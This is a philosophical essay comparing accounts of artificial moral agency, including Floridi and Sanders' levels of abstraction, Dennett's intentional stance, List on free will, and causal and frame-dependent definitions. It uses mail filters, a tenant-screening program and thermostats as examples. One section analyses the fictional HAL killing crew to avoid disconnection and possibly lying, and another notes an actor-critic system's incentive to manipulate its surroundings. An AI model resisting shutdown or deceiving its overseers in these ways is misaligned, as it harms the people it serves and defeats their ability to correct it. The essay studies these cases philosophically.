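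For Floridi and Sanders, a system is an agent if what an observer records at a stated level of abstraction meets their three conditions, whether or not calling it an agent helps anyone. Dennett, by contrast, holds that people should adopt the intentional stance only where it helps them predict, so Floridi's complaint that Dennett never defends his choice of levels is unfair. Floridi also lets predictive success count when people rank levels, but Dennett uses it to decide whether something has beliefs and desires at all.

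A plain thermostat fails Floridi and Sanders' tests because it is not autonomous. Dennett counts it as an intentional system, but only barely, because talk of its desires adds so little. Bennett's discussion of animals suggests a way to exclude it. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and a physiological account is unlikely to show what these cases have in common. Saying that the animal wants food identifies a real unity in its behaviour. A mechanical account of a plain thermostat leaves out no such unity, because the same strip closes the switch every time.

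### Reading the code

Reading a program's code can remove its agency in Floridi and Sanders' sense but not in Dennett's. A filter that seemed to change its rules turns out, like Menace, to apply a fixed rule to changing data, so it no longer counts as adaptable. But an engineer who has read every line of a chess program can still say that it moved its queen because a pawn attacked it. Dennett never denied that a mechanism produces the behaviour, so finding the mechanism does not refute him.

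| | Passes Floridi and Sanders' tests | Intentional system for Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| a plain thermostat | no | yes, but barely |
| a chess program with fixed rules | no | yes |
| the mail filter, code hidden | yes | yes |
| the mail filter, code read | no | yes |

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf distinguished programs that can change their tables from programs that cannot. Dennett's intentional stance does not depend on this distinction, since a program could play excellent chess from a fixed table.

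Knowledge of the mechanism can still make the intentional stance pointless. If an opponent learns from a program's code that it only replays ten memorised games, the opponent can look up the next move and no longer needs to ascribe desires to the program. How much the stance helps also depends on who is predicting. Dennett accepted from the start that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict anything, even human beings. Bennett's point limits this relativity, because such a being could predict each of an animal's movements without noticing that most of them were ways of getting food.

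### Who is to blame when HAL kills?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL runs a spaceship. After two of the astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three crew members in hibernation. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which later appeared online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), Dennett asks whether a computer could be guilty of murder.

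Dennett begins with *mens rea*, the guilty mind that English and American law requires for murder. It can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence, but it need not include any feeling. He thinks many computer programs already have simple purposes and beliefs. His example is the first game of Deep Blue's 1996 match against Kasparov. While Kasparov attacked its king, Deep Blue worked out that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move its designers would never have dared to consider. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, won the game, just as people credit Kasparov's wins to him and not to his teachers.

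But Dennett does not think that Deep Blue could be morally responsible for anything. It can do nothing on a chessboard that deserves blame, since it cannot think of cheating. According to Dennett, a morally responsible agent must also have higher-order intentional states, such as beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue cannot examine its own habits of thought. It avoids searching the same line of play twice only because its designers built in that policy.

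HAL seems to have higher-order states. It says it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, and it admits to a suspicion about the mission that it cannot get rid of. When it tells Dave, the surviving astronaut, that it is enthusiastic about the mission, it may be sincere or trying to save itself. Dennett thinks only a being with higher-order states could do either. To be blameworthy, HAL would also need to know something about human life and have a little empathy, though not much, since people blame one another despite serious failures of imagination.

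HAL is therefore a candidate for blame, and Dennett considers several possible excuses without reaching a verdict. The strain of the mission may have caused something like a mental breakdown. HAL's training may have amounted to brainwashing, if it left HAL unable to respond to reasons. Or HAL may have acted in self-defence. Dave removed its memory units without destroying them, which Dennett would call assault, not murder, but HAL may not have known that the removal was reversible. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it.

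Floridi and Sanders could answer much more quickly. HAL interacts, acts unprompted and learns, and it has caused four deaths, so it is a moral agent and accountable for an evil. The excuses matter only to whether it is also responsible, so Dave can disconnect it without considering them. Since he leaves the memory units intact, he isolates HAL rather than deleting it. He does need to act before anyone could hold a trial.

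But HAL's intentions also matter before anyone asks about blame. If HAL cut off the crew's life support because it had learned to misread a sensor, Dave could correct the reading and trust its other reports. If it planned the killings and is lying about them, he can't trust anything it tells him. Floridi leaves intentions to a second stage, when people ask about responsibility, but Dave needs to know them to prevent the next death. Dennett's stance lets him form and test a view of them. Floridi and Sanders' description may be enough for a mail filter, which has no intentions to hide.

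### Going by appearances

Dennett's test can contradict how a machine appears, whereas Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, relies on appearance. He argues that people never observe one another's mental states, even in court, and that they hold others responsible because of how those others appear to them. If a robot appeared to act freely and to know what it was doing, people would be justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it, whatever was going on inside. They should then respond with virtual blame, which would require only that the robot look unhappy. Coeckelbergh did not think any robot of the time appeared to be a moral agent, so he wanted people to keep blaming designers and users.

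He has two objections to Floridi and Sanders. The first is that their approach is not free of a human point of view, because people decide what to group together as a system. This is true, but it barely weakens their argument, since Floridi accepts that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose. The second is that they assume, like the philosophers who require a mind, that they can look past appearances to what a thing really is. This misreads them, because they call something an agent only at a stated level, and Floridi rejects questions about what a system is apart from any level.

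Coeckelbergh's proposal lacks a check that Dennett's provides. On Dennett's account, someone who takes a grimacing robot to be in pain will predict that it avoids whatever hurt it, and has reason to reconsider if it does not. If appearance alone matters, a company could make its mail filter a better candidate for virtual responsibility by giving it a face and an apologetic voice, even if it sorted messages exactly as before. Coeckelbergh replies that some perceptions are more adequate than others, as when a court carefully reconstructs a crime. But a careful reconstruction is better because it uses more evidence of what the defendant knew and intended, so he still faces the question of fact he hoped to avoid.

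### Free will at the level of the agent

Floridi said that artificial agents are free because they are nondeterministic, which seemed to let a company give its software freedom by hiding the code. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's approach to set a stricter standard. A system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
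- It sometimes has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It controls what it does, in the sense that its intentional states make the difference to its actions.

List argues that even a deterministic program can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a program is in state M on a coarse description, and a finer description divides M into m₁ and m₂. In m₁ the program always accepts an offer, and in m₂ it always refuses. The finer state determines what the program will do, but at the coarse level both actions are possible from M.

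The third condition concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. List's intention to vote yes controls the raising of his arm because he would not have raised it without the intention, and with the intention he would still have raised it in similar circumstances. The precise state of his brain is too detailed to meet this condition, since he would also have raised his arm if his brain had been in any of many slightly different states.

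The company can still hide its code, because a coarse description is always available. List therefore requires that treating the system as an agent that makes choices explains it better than not doing so. A thermostat fails this test because the mechanical explanation is simpler. List also excludes chess computers, arguing that a fixed rule takes the computer from each position to the next. This is less convincing for a program as strong as Deep Blue, because stating the rule would probably require mentioning how the program ranks its moves. List concedes in a footnote that the explanation might then still be about choice.

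In the paper's first version, from late 2024, List required the description of the system as an agent to be indispensable. By March 2025 it only had to be superior. The weaker requirement is more sensible, because a patient enough engineer could in principle trace every step of any program, so describing it as an agent would never be strictly indispensable.

List is also more of a realist than Dennett. For Dennett, anything that people can usefully predict from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List allows that success in explaining a system this way may only be evidence that it is an agent, as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive. People could then predict a system well and still be wrong about whether it is an agent.

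List thinks his view is closer to Floridi and Sanders' than it first appears. In his reading, they set free will aside because they took it to require special inner states that only human or superhuman beings have. If it requires only his three conditions, some of their agents may have free will. The mail filter probably doesn't, since its word counts adequately explain what it does. The two views differ over systems that act only when someone prompts them. List compares these to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant, while Floridi and Sanders require a system to change state unprompted. List does not infer moral agency from free will, because he thinks a moral agent must also be capable of moral thought.

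### Agents in causal models

Computer scientists have since formalized the idea of predicting a system's behavior from its goals. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed an algorithm for finding agents in data. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a related definition. They use causal models in which every variable has a mechanism, meaning whatever determines how its value depends on the others. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, a rule for acting. The context *c* consists of all the other mechanisms, and a utility function *U* gives each outcome a number. A policy *s* is a best response in context *c* if

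E[*U* | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[*U* | *s*′, *c*] for every available policy *s*′

where E stands for the expected value. A system is an agent with utility *U* if its policy is a best response in every context. Jørgensen and colleagues also allow other standards of rationality, but this is the main one they use.

A thermostat illustrates the definition. Suppose its utility is higher the closer the room is to 18 degrees, and its policy is to switch on whenever the room is colder than that. An electrician then mistakenly connects it to a cooler instead of a heater. The best policy is now to switch on when the room is warmer than 18 degrees, but a plain thermostat keeps its old policy and makes a cold room colder, so it is not an agent with that utility. The test is idealised, since a person would also need time to notice the electrician's mistake.

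However, the definition lets an observer choose the utility function. If *U* is 0 for every outcome, everything is an agent, because all policies are equally good and whatever a thing does is a best response. Even the size of the next earthquake would count as the decision of an indifferent agent. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a description avoids false predictions only by making no informative ones.

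They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts. This excludes the plain thermostat whatever its utility, because its policy never changes. But under a constant utility function every policy is a best response, so something that changed its behaviour haphazardly from one context to another would still count as a non-trivial agent. To exclude such cases, the definition would also have to require a utility function that favours some policies over others.

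Non-trivial agency, like adaptability, requires the rule by which a system acts (its policy) to vary. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the variation must serve a goal. Reading the mail filter's code need not refute the claim that the filter is such an agent, and may even confirm that it would have learned to deliver newsletters if its user had kept them. But the modeller has to decide whether the filter's learned scores are part of its policy or an ordinary variable to which it applies a fixed policy. If they are an ordinary variable, the policy never changes, and the filter stops being a non-trivial agent, just as it stopped being adaptable.

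### Two parts that act as one agent

The definition is more useful when several agents might together form another agent. In an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards, the actor chooses an action and the critic predicts its reward. The actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right a reward of 3. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor goes right. If somebody swaps the rewards, the critic revises its predictions and the actor goes left. The pair behaves like a single agent that wants the reward. But if the critic were forced to keep its old predictions after the swap, the actor would keep choosing the worse action.

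Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could describe the pair as a single agent, but according to Jørgensen and colleagues they did not argue for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove it for a simple case. A coarse model is a valid abstraction of a finer one if both give the same results when somebody intervenes, once the intervention and its results have been translated into the coarse model's terms. In the simple case, a model with one reward-maximising agent passes this test. Floridi's consistency condition is weaker because it compares only the behaviours that two descriptions allow, not what would happen if someone changed the system.

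The choice of model matters in practice, because an engineer who checked only the parts of a system could miss a danger in the whole. A standard method for finding incentives suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, but that the system as a whole does.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a country can be described as a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors in these predictions with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

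| How each country decides | Error when treated as one agent | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| a vote with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| one citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With the first two methods, treating a country as an agent removed about nine tenths or more of the error. When a random citizen decided, treating the country as an agent made the predictions slightly worse. A single agent might still fit such a country, because the researchers had to train a neural network to connect the citizens' preferences to the country's, and the training may have failed. But random choice plausibly makes a country harder to treat as one agent with a stable goal. Floridi, by contrast, mentioned Menace's apparently random choice of moves when he classed it as autonomous, so the same randomness could help a country pass one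 of his tests for agency.

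## Does the choice of level make moral agency arbitrary?

Suppose a company sells a mail filter whose code it keeps secret, and later publishes the code without changing how the filter works. Before publication, a user who had watched the filter learn could call it a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders' sense, since it passed their three tests and could cause somebody to lose a job. Afterwards, a user who has read the code sees only a fixed procedure for updating a table of word counts. At that level of abstraction the filter is not adaptable, so it is not a moral agent. If the company then lost every copy of the code, the filter would presumably become a moral agent again.

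Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Something is a moral agent only if it passes the three tests at a stated level.
2. The filter passes at a level that leaves out its code and fails at a level that includes it.
3. The filter does the same things to the same people whichever level an observer uses.
4. Whether something is a moral agent should depend on what it is and does, not on what an observer chooses to record.
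5. Therefore the three tests do not pick out moral agents.

Floridi and Sanders accept the first three steps, as their differing verdicts on Menace show, and reject the fourth. They can also deny contradicting themselves, because "it passes at the user's level" and "it fails at the engineer's level" are both true, and remain true after the company publishes the code. But Floridi also thinks the appropriate level for a program depends on whether its users can read the code. On that view, the company's decision to publish changes which verdict people ought to adopt, which is much harder to defend.

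One possible response is to call something an agent, without mentioning a level, if it passes the three tests at one or more levels. In *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, Floridi (2010) uses a rule of this form to check whether something exists. He says ghosts do not exist because there is no level of abstraction at which anyone can interact with them.

Under such a rule, publishing the code would make no difference, because the user's level would still be available. But the rule would also count anything as an agent if it looks like one when an observer records little enough about it. The paint that signals cracks in bridges would qualify. Requiring *x* to pass at every level would be too strict, because nobody passes at a level whose only observable is height. Floridi and Sanders therefore need some way to tell good levels from bad ones.

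### Natural levels

Floridi sometimes writes as if some levels are natural. He describes Menace as an agent at one level but not at another, "equally natural" one. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, replies that there are no natural levels. He concludes that the level Floridi and Sanders construct for moral agents is "too artificial and too simple" to be a natural characterisation of morality.

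These two claims fit together awkwardly. If no level is natural, then the one Floridi and Sanders chose is no more artificial than one that included beliefs and intentions. Lucas may mean that nobody can characterise morality by picking any set of observables. Demir reads him roughly this way, tracing the artificiality mainly to Floridi's theory being only formally defined.

But something can be artificial without being arbitrary. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18. That number is a convention, and it is certainly too simple, since some people of 16 have better judgement than some of 30. Yet a country that chose 4 or 60 would have made a mistake, given what the age of adulthood is for. Lucas's complaint about simplicity is therefore the more serious one, because the level might leave out something that matters for its purpose. Nobody can tell whether it does without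 knowing what that purpose is.

### Pluralism without relativism

Floridi's reply to the charge of arbitrariness also depends on purposes. He calls his position pluralism without relativism, meaning that several levels can be legitimate but not that "anything goes". He says people can compare levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet someone's demands for explanation and prediction. By the last standard, the buyer's level for wine is better than the taster's when a restaurant has to reorder.

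Announcing a level is therefore not enough. In the abstract of *Turing's Three Philosophical Lessons and the Philosophy of Information*, Floridi credits Turing with insisting that people can ask a question meaningfully only if they specify the *correct* level. The correct level is not always the most detailed one. In his 2010 replies to critics, Floridi remarks that there is no difference between Wimbledon and the World Cup in Newtonian physics. A physicist could record the path of every ball and foot and still not know who was winning. So an engineer who has read the filter's code does not automatically have the better description.

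Each of Floridi's three standards can be applied to the published filter. Coherence gives no reason to prefer the user's description to the engineer's, because the two already meet Floridi's consistency condition. Calling the filter "adaptable" is a judgment about the whole description, not the value of an observable, and the condition does not make such a judgment at one level hold at another. Floridi compares consistent levels to the interlocking answers of a crossword, which leave few possible solutions, but here the two consistent descriptions still give different verdicts on whether the filter is adaptable.

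The standard about data favours the engineer, because once the code is public, a user who ignores it leaves out information relevant to what the filter will do next. If the standard were applied strictly, the filter would lose its agency on the day its code was published, which Floridi's critics find absurd.

That leaves explanation and prediction, to which Floridi adds practical aims. He holds that people want information mainly to interact with the world and to build or change it. His example is a vending machine, whose makers know how it works inside while its customers have only the buttons and the slot. The customers' level is good for buying a drink, and the makers' level is good for repairs. The two levels don't conflict, because nobody has to choose between those purposes.

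### Maker, user and victim

Purposes can also conflict. Suppose a software firm sells a letting agency a program that decides which applicants to accept as tenants. The program retrains itself every night on the agency's records of who has fallen behind with the rent. Last winter, several tenants who had often moved house fell behind. Nadia has moved four times in three years, and the program rejects her.

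| Whose level | What it records | Is the program an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| the firm that made it | all applications and decisions, the nightly retraining and the code | no, because a fixed procedure updates its scores |
| the letting agency that uses it | all applications and decisions, and the nightly retraining | yes |
| Nadia, whom it refused | one application and one decision | no, because nothing shows that its rule ever changes |

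The firm uses its level to find faults, and the agency uses its level to predict what sort of applicant the program will accept next month. Nadia wants somewhere to live and a reason for the refusal. Her level is the least detailed of the three because nobody has shown her more, not because she needs the least detail. The only level available to someone may therefore not be appropriate to that person's purpose, and Floridi does not distinguish availability from appropriateness in his remarks about hidden code.

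The firm's level would serve Nadia best because it would show her how heavily her four moves counted, but the program is not an agent at that level. Floridi's ranking thus implies that no moral agent in his sense refused her if her purpose takes priority, and that one did if the agency's purpose does. The agency may also like the second verdict for a bad reason, because it could then tell Nadia that the program made the decision. Johnson and Miller worried about levels that hide people in this way.

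Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller later added a level for society to their levels for users and designers because, as Demir explains, artificial agents affect society as a whole and not only individuals. At this level, one might observe that people who have fled violent partners also tend to move often, and that the letting program refuses most of them. Neither Nadia nor the agency would notice this pattern, which is plainly relevant to whether the program does harm. But landlords and tenants both belong to society and want different things from the program, so the extra level does not settle whose purpose should prevail.

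Floridi's ranking works well among people who share a purpose. Choosing a level is then like choosing a map. A walker needs contours and a driver needs roads, but this doesn't make geography arbitrary. When purposes conflict, however, people have to judge whose purposes matter more, which is a moral judgement that the method of abstraction doesn't help them make.

### A complete model of Alice

The published code causes trouble for a second reason, which concerns human beings. Let *s*ₜ be a system's state at time *t*, *i*ₜ its input, and *r*ₜ the rule by which it changes state at that time. If experience can change the rule, the system obeys two equations:

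*s*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*r*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

An observer who sees only the inputs and the state finds that the rule changes, so the system is adaptable. Now suppose that a better-informed observer counts the current rule as part of the state and writes *z*ₜ for the pair (*s*ₜ, *r*ₜ). Both equations then become one:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

*F* computes the next *s* using *r*ₜ and the next *r* using *g*. *F* never changes, so the system is not adaptable at this level. Menace likewise no longer counts as adaptable once somebody opens its matchboxes.

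The same step applies to people as well as to beads and computer code. When Alice burns her fingers on a pan and uses a cloth the next time, something in her brain has changed. A complete model of her would include the connections between her neurons as part of her state, and a fixed law for how experience alters them. At that level, Alice is not adaptable and so is not a moral agent. Randomness in her behavior would not change this. Menace still draws its beads at random when the boxes are open, and *F* could likewise give fixed probabilities for Alice's next state.

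Someone might reply that nobody has such a model, and Floridi leaves open whether anyone ever could. But few people would accept that Alice is a moral agent only because neuroscientists lack this model, and that she would stop being one if they developed it.

Floridi can also appeal to his view that people can fairly compare analyses only if they share a level. Those who call Alice an agent and the filter a mere mechanism are usually looking at Alice from outside and at the filter from inside. Both are agents when viewed from outside, and neither is when viewed from inside. Floridi also requires that human beings count as moral agents at whatever level people use, which rules out the view from inside for both. The symmetry between Alice and the filter, which seemed to show that the account was absurd, therefore gives him a reason to keep the user's level even after the company publishes the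 code.

This reason is stronger than the one about hidden code and would replace it. Floridi could no longer say that the level with the code suited early software simply because anybody could read the code. But this reason excludes only levels at which people fail to be agents. It does not exclude a level that includes beliefs and intentions, where people qualify as agents and the filter does not. It therefore answers the engineer who has read the code, but not philosophers such as Himma and Semler, who think the user's level leaves out the agent's mind.

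It would be simpler to deny that a complete description removes adaptability in the first place. An engineer who has read the filter's code knows better than anybody that it learns. She can say how many newsletters a user must throw away before it stops delivering them. Floridi and Sanders could call a system adaptable if different experiences would lead it to respond differently to the same input:

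P(output | input, history *h*) ≠ P(output | input, history *h*′) for some *h* and *h*′

Reading the code could confirm this, and so could a complete model of Alice. Unfortunately, the wiring of a bedside lamp with a single button could confirm it too. Each press does the opposite of the last one, so the lamp has a memory of one press, but hardly anyone would say that it learns.

### Four choices behind a verdict

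The engineer Lotfi Zadeh recognized this difficulty in 1963. He suggested that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so people should ask what a system is adaptive to rather than whether it is adaptive. The lamp, for example, is adaptive to presses of its button and little else.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) work on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards, and most of them are at Google DeepMind. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they quote Zadeh in support of a more general claim, that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments. Each of the four parts of their account of agency needs its own commitment.

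An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns with a neural network might include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice matters because the best way for the program to act can depend on it.

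An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues, drawing on Kenton and colleagues, say that whether something counts as a source in a causal model depends on which variables the modeller includes.

The third requirement is a goal, which Floridi and Sanders leave out of their tests. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves just as it would if that were its goal. A rock might likewise have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour, as Jørgensen and colleagues also found. Researchers avoid such results by adding a principle, such as a preference for simpler goals, and that principle becomes part of the frame.

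Finally, an agent must be adaptive, which for Abel and colleagues means that its inputs influence its outputs. This is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call interactivity, but the same ambiguity arises. Suppose a program always makes the same move in the same position. An observer who counts any change of output as adaptation will call the program adaptive, since it moves differently in different positions. Another observer will say it applies one fixed function and is not adaptive.

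Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They have shown that agency often depends on a choice, but their examples do not support their claim that the choice is arbitrary. Bohr's stick counts as part of the person when she is using it to feel her way in the dark, and as part of the world when she is inspecting it. Her activity gives a reason to draw the boundary in one place or the other. Most of their claims are also limited to many systems, or nearly all, which allows for clear cases where every frame that anyone has reason to use gives the same answer.

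They admit they do not know how to choose a frame or which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate they mention is Dennett's intentional stance, which could become a rule about predictive or explanatory power. Such a rule would help a researcher more than it would help Nadia, because the firm, the agency and Nadia each want to predict or explain something different about the program that refused her.

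### A search for an objective test

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject this whole approach. If agency depends on an observer's frame, they object, then it is a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They also think that outward behaviour is a poor guide, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose to look at how a system transforms information, and sort systems into three classes:

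- A Class I system reacts to its input and has no memory. Its output is the input, scaled up or down, plus some noise.
- A Class II system has a memory, so its response depends on past as well as present inputs, but it transforms them by a fixed rule.
- A Class III system has a rule that changes as a result of the system's own activity.

In symbols, a Class III system turns its input *I*ₜ into a response *R*ₜ by a transformation *T*ₜ, which then changes according to an adaptation rule *G*:

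*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + noise

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Kagan and colleagues claim that belonging to Class III is necessary for a system to be an agent, but not that it is sufficient. The bedside lamp would be in Class II, so the scheme seems to distinguish memory from learning, as a definition of adaptability needs to do.

To show that the line between Class II and Class III is measurable, Kagan and colleagues simulated a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. They compared an ordinary memristor with one that also adjusts its own sensitivity, as sensory receptors do. They fed both a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and estimated how strongly each responded in successive windows of about four seconds. The ordinary memristor's response settled to a constant strength, while the self-adjusting one responded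 more and more strongly as the signal sped up. They put the ordinary memristor in Class II and the self-adjusting one in Class III.

The difference between the two devices is real, but the classes do not capture it. An ordinary memristor has an internal variable η, which sets its resistance 𝓡. If *V* is the voltage and *i* the current, then

*i* = *V* / 𝓡(η)

dη/dt = *a* *i* − *b* η

where *a* and *b* are constants. The voltage is the input and the current is the response. The transformation is division by 𝓡, and 𝓡 changes in a way that depends only on its present value and on the response. That is exactly what the definition of Class III requires. Kagan and colleagues keep the device in Class II because the form of its law and the constants in it never change. But the self-adjusting memristor also changes its sensitivity by laws with a fixed form and fixed constants, so by the same reasoning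 it belongs in Class II as well.

This is the same problem as with the open matchboxes. The rule is fixed if we count η as part of the state, but it changes if we count the resistance as part of the rule. Kagan and colleagues treat the fast variable as state and the slow ones as adjustments to the rule. That convention is sensible, and anyone can measure how fast a variable changes, but someone still has to decide how slowly it must change to count as an adjustment to the rule. They make a similar choice when they set the window for their measurements, and they warn that a window that is too short gives unstable estimates and one that is too long can smooth the adaptation away. They also take these measurements from the devices' inputs and outputs, a kind of evidence they had said was inadequate by itself.

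Floridi and Sanders' treatment of thermostats raises further doubts. They list one on-off thermostat under Class I and another under Class II. In Class I, one should be able to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but nobody can tell from a heater that is on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. The thermostat in their simulation switches on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it works more like a timer.

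The scheme is still useful. Once people agree on a time scale and on what counts as state, whether a device adapts is a matter of fact that any laboratory can check. But Floridi says the same about levels of abstraction. Kagan and colleagues have designed a good level for studying adaptation, but they have not removed the need to choose one.

### Speed and agency

A property can depend on a frame and still be objective, so they are also wrong to suppose that it can't. A passenger walking forward in a train that is doing 120 kilometres an hour might be moving at 5 relative to the train and 125 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and anyone can convert one to the other by adding or subtracting 120.

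The relativity of speed also causes no moral trouble, because the practical question usually determines which frame of reference to use. A driver who passes a school at 90 is not excused by having been at rest relative to her passenger. The speed limit is defined relative to the road because that is where the children are, and nobody has to settle whether the car was "really" moving to apply it.

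Agency resembles speed in some respects. The engineer can work out from the code that users will see the filter as adaptable, much as a guard on the train can work out the passenger's speed relative to the track. Some facts are also the same for everyone. The program refused Nadia, who still has nowhere to live, and it would have accepted her if it had learned from different tenants.

If these shared facts are enough to decide what people should do, the relativity of agency is harmless, but it is unclear why anyone needs to call the program a moral agent. If something else depends on the term, people have to know which level counts. For example, whoever keeps Floridi's list of member agents must either include the letting program or leave it out, and cannot include it only at the letting agency's level. Floridi and Sanders do not say which level the list should use, whereas a speed limit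 has a set frame of reference.

### What a rule for choosing levels would need

A principled rule would have to meet at least these conditions:

- People can apply it before they know the verdict, so that nobody can pick a level to get the answer they want.
- It uses the same level for everything it compares, human beings included.
- Its verdict does not change just because somebody publishes or hides information.
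- It says what belongs to a system's state and what belongs to its rule.
- It says whose purpose takes priority when purposes conflict.

One way to meet most of them is to start from a decision that somebody has to make, and to include whatever matters to making it well. Suppose the decision is how to stop the program from refusing people like Nadia. The level should then include whether the program would respond to corrected records, and how quickly. It would respond whether or not the firm had published its code, so the firm, the agency and Nadia should all conclude that the program adapts, even though they know very different amounts about it.

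Suppose instead that we are deciding who owes Nadia an explanation. The level should now include the firm's choice to let the program use house moves, the agency's choice to rely on the program, and whether the program can understand or give a reason. The firm and the agency owe her an explanation, but the program does not. This is consistent with the verdict that the program adapts, because the two verdicts concern different questions.

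The last condition is still the hardest to meet, because someone has to decide that stopping these refusals matters more than, say, saving the agency the cost of retraining the program, and no choice of observables can show that it does.

Floridi and Sanders could adopt a rule of this kind, but they would have to give up the claims that a fixed updating procedure shows that a program does not adapt and that hidden code makes a level appropriate. They might also have to bring intentions back into their account, since some decisions, such as Dave's about how to stop HAL, depend on them.

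## Does the account admit too many moral agents?

People who agree on a level of abstraction can still think that Floridi and Sanders count too many things as moral agents. They may object that if a mail filter is a moral agent, a thermostat or a mousetrap should be one too. This objection often treats two separate conditions as one. Something must first pass the three tests for agency, and it is then a moral agent if it can cause good or evil. A flood can drown a village, but it is not a moral agent because it fails the tests for agency. When Menace plays noughts and crosses with a researcher, it passes those tests but cannot cause good or evil, so it is not a moral agent either.

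A critic who thinks that a thermostat is not an agent wants a stricter test for agency. Another might accept that a mail filter is an agent, as computer scientists do, but deny that it is a moral agent, and so want a stricter test for which agents count as moral.

### Four devices with their insides hidden

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders claim that most things are not agents at any level of abstraction. Otherwise, they add, people might end up discussing the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, which they consider absurd. But they don't show that the strip fails the tests. Their claim is also very strong, because any finite, non-empty set of observables counts as a level, and the strip would have to pass at only one to be an agent.

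A critic can look for that level by reversing what happened to Menace when somebody opened its boxes. Take a simple device, hide its inner state, and record what goes in and what comes out. Let *s* be the state the observer can see, *i* the visible input and *h* the hidden state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *i*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ, *i*ₜ)

The device looks adaptable if its inputs change *h* and *h* affects how it responds to later inputs. It looks autonomous if *h* can change *s* when no input arrives. The method therefore works on any device whose hidden part stores information about past inputs and sometimes changes *s* without input.

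Suppose an observer watches four devices for three months without looking inside them:

- A plain thermostat, locked at 18 degrees, turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer.
- A learning thermostat notices that a family turns the heating down at half past eight on weekdays. After two weeks it does so by itself.
- A fixed-rule filter puts every message containing "you have won" in the junk folder.
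- A learning filter adjusts to its user's corrections. Each night it goes through the inbox again and removes anything it now rates as junk.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent | Can cause good or evil | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain thermostat | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| learning thermostat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| fixed-rule filter | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
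| learning filter | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These results favour Floridi and Sanders. Hiding the metal strip inside the plain thermostat does not help the critic, because the strip keeps no record of earlier temperatures. Making the inputs visible weakens the critic's case, because the observer can then see what prompted each change, as Floridi noted of the colour-changing thermostat.

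But the plain thermostat passes if its dial is unlocked and it has a clock that turns the heating on at six every morning. The clock makes it autonomous. If the observer sees people turn the dial but does not record its position, the heater will come on at 19 degrees one day and stay off at 19 degrees the next because of what people did to the thermostat. An ordinary heating control with a timer is then an agent at this level of abstraction.

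The knife strip can pass too, if somebody watches it for long enough. Suppose it hangs near a cooker, and heat and knocks weaken its magnet. The observer records which knives people put on it and which ones stay up, but not the strength of the magnet. The strip is interactive because it takes knives and holds or drops them. It is adaptable because, after eight years of knocks, it no longer holds a cleaver that it held easily when new. It is autonomous because one night a knife falls with nobody in the kitchen. If the knife lands on a sleeping dog, the strip has caused an evil, so it is a moral agent on this account.

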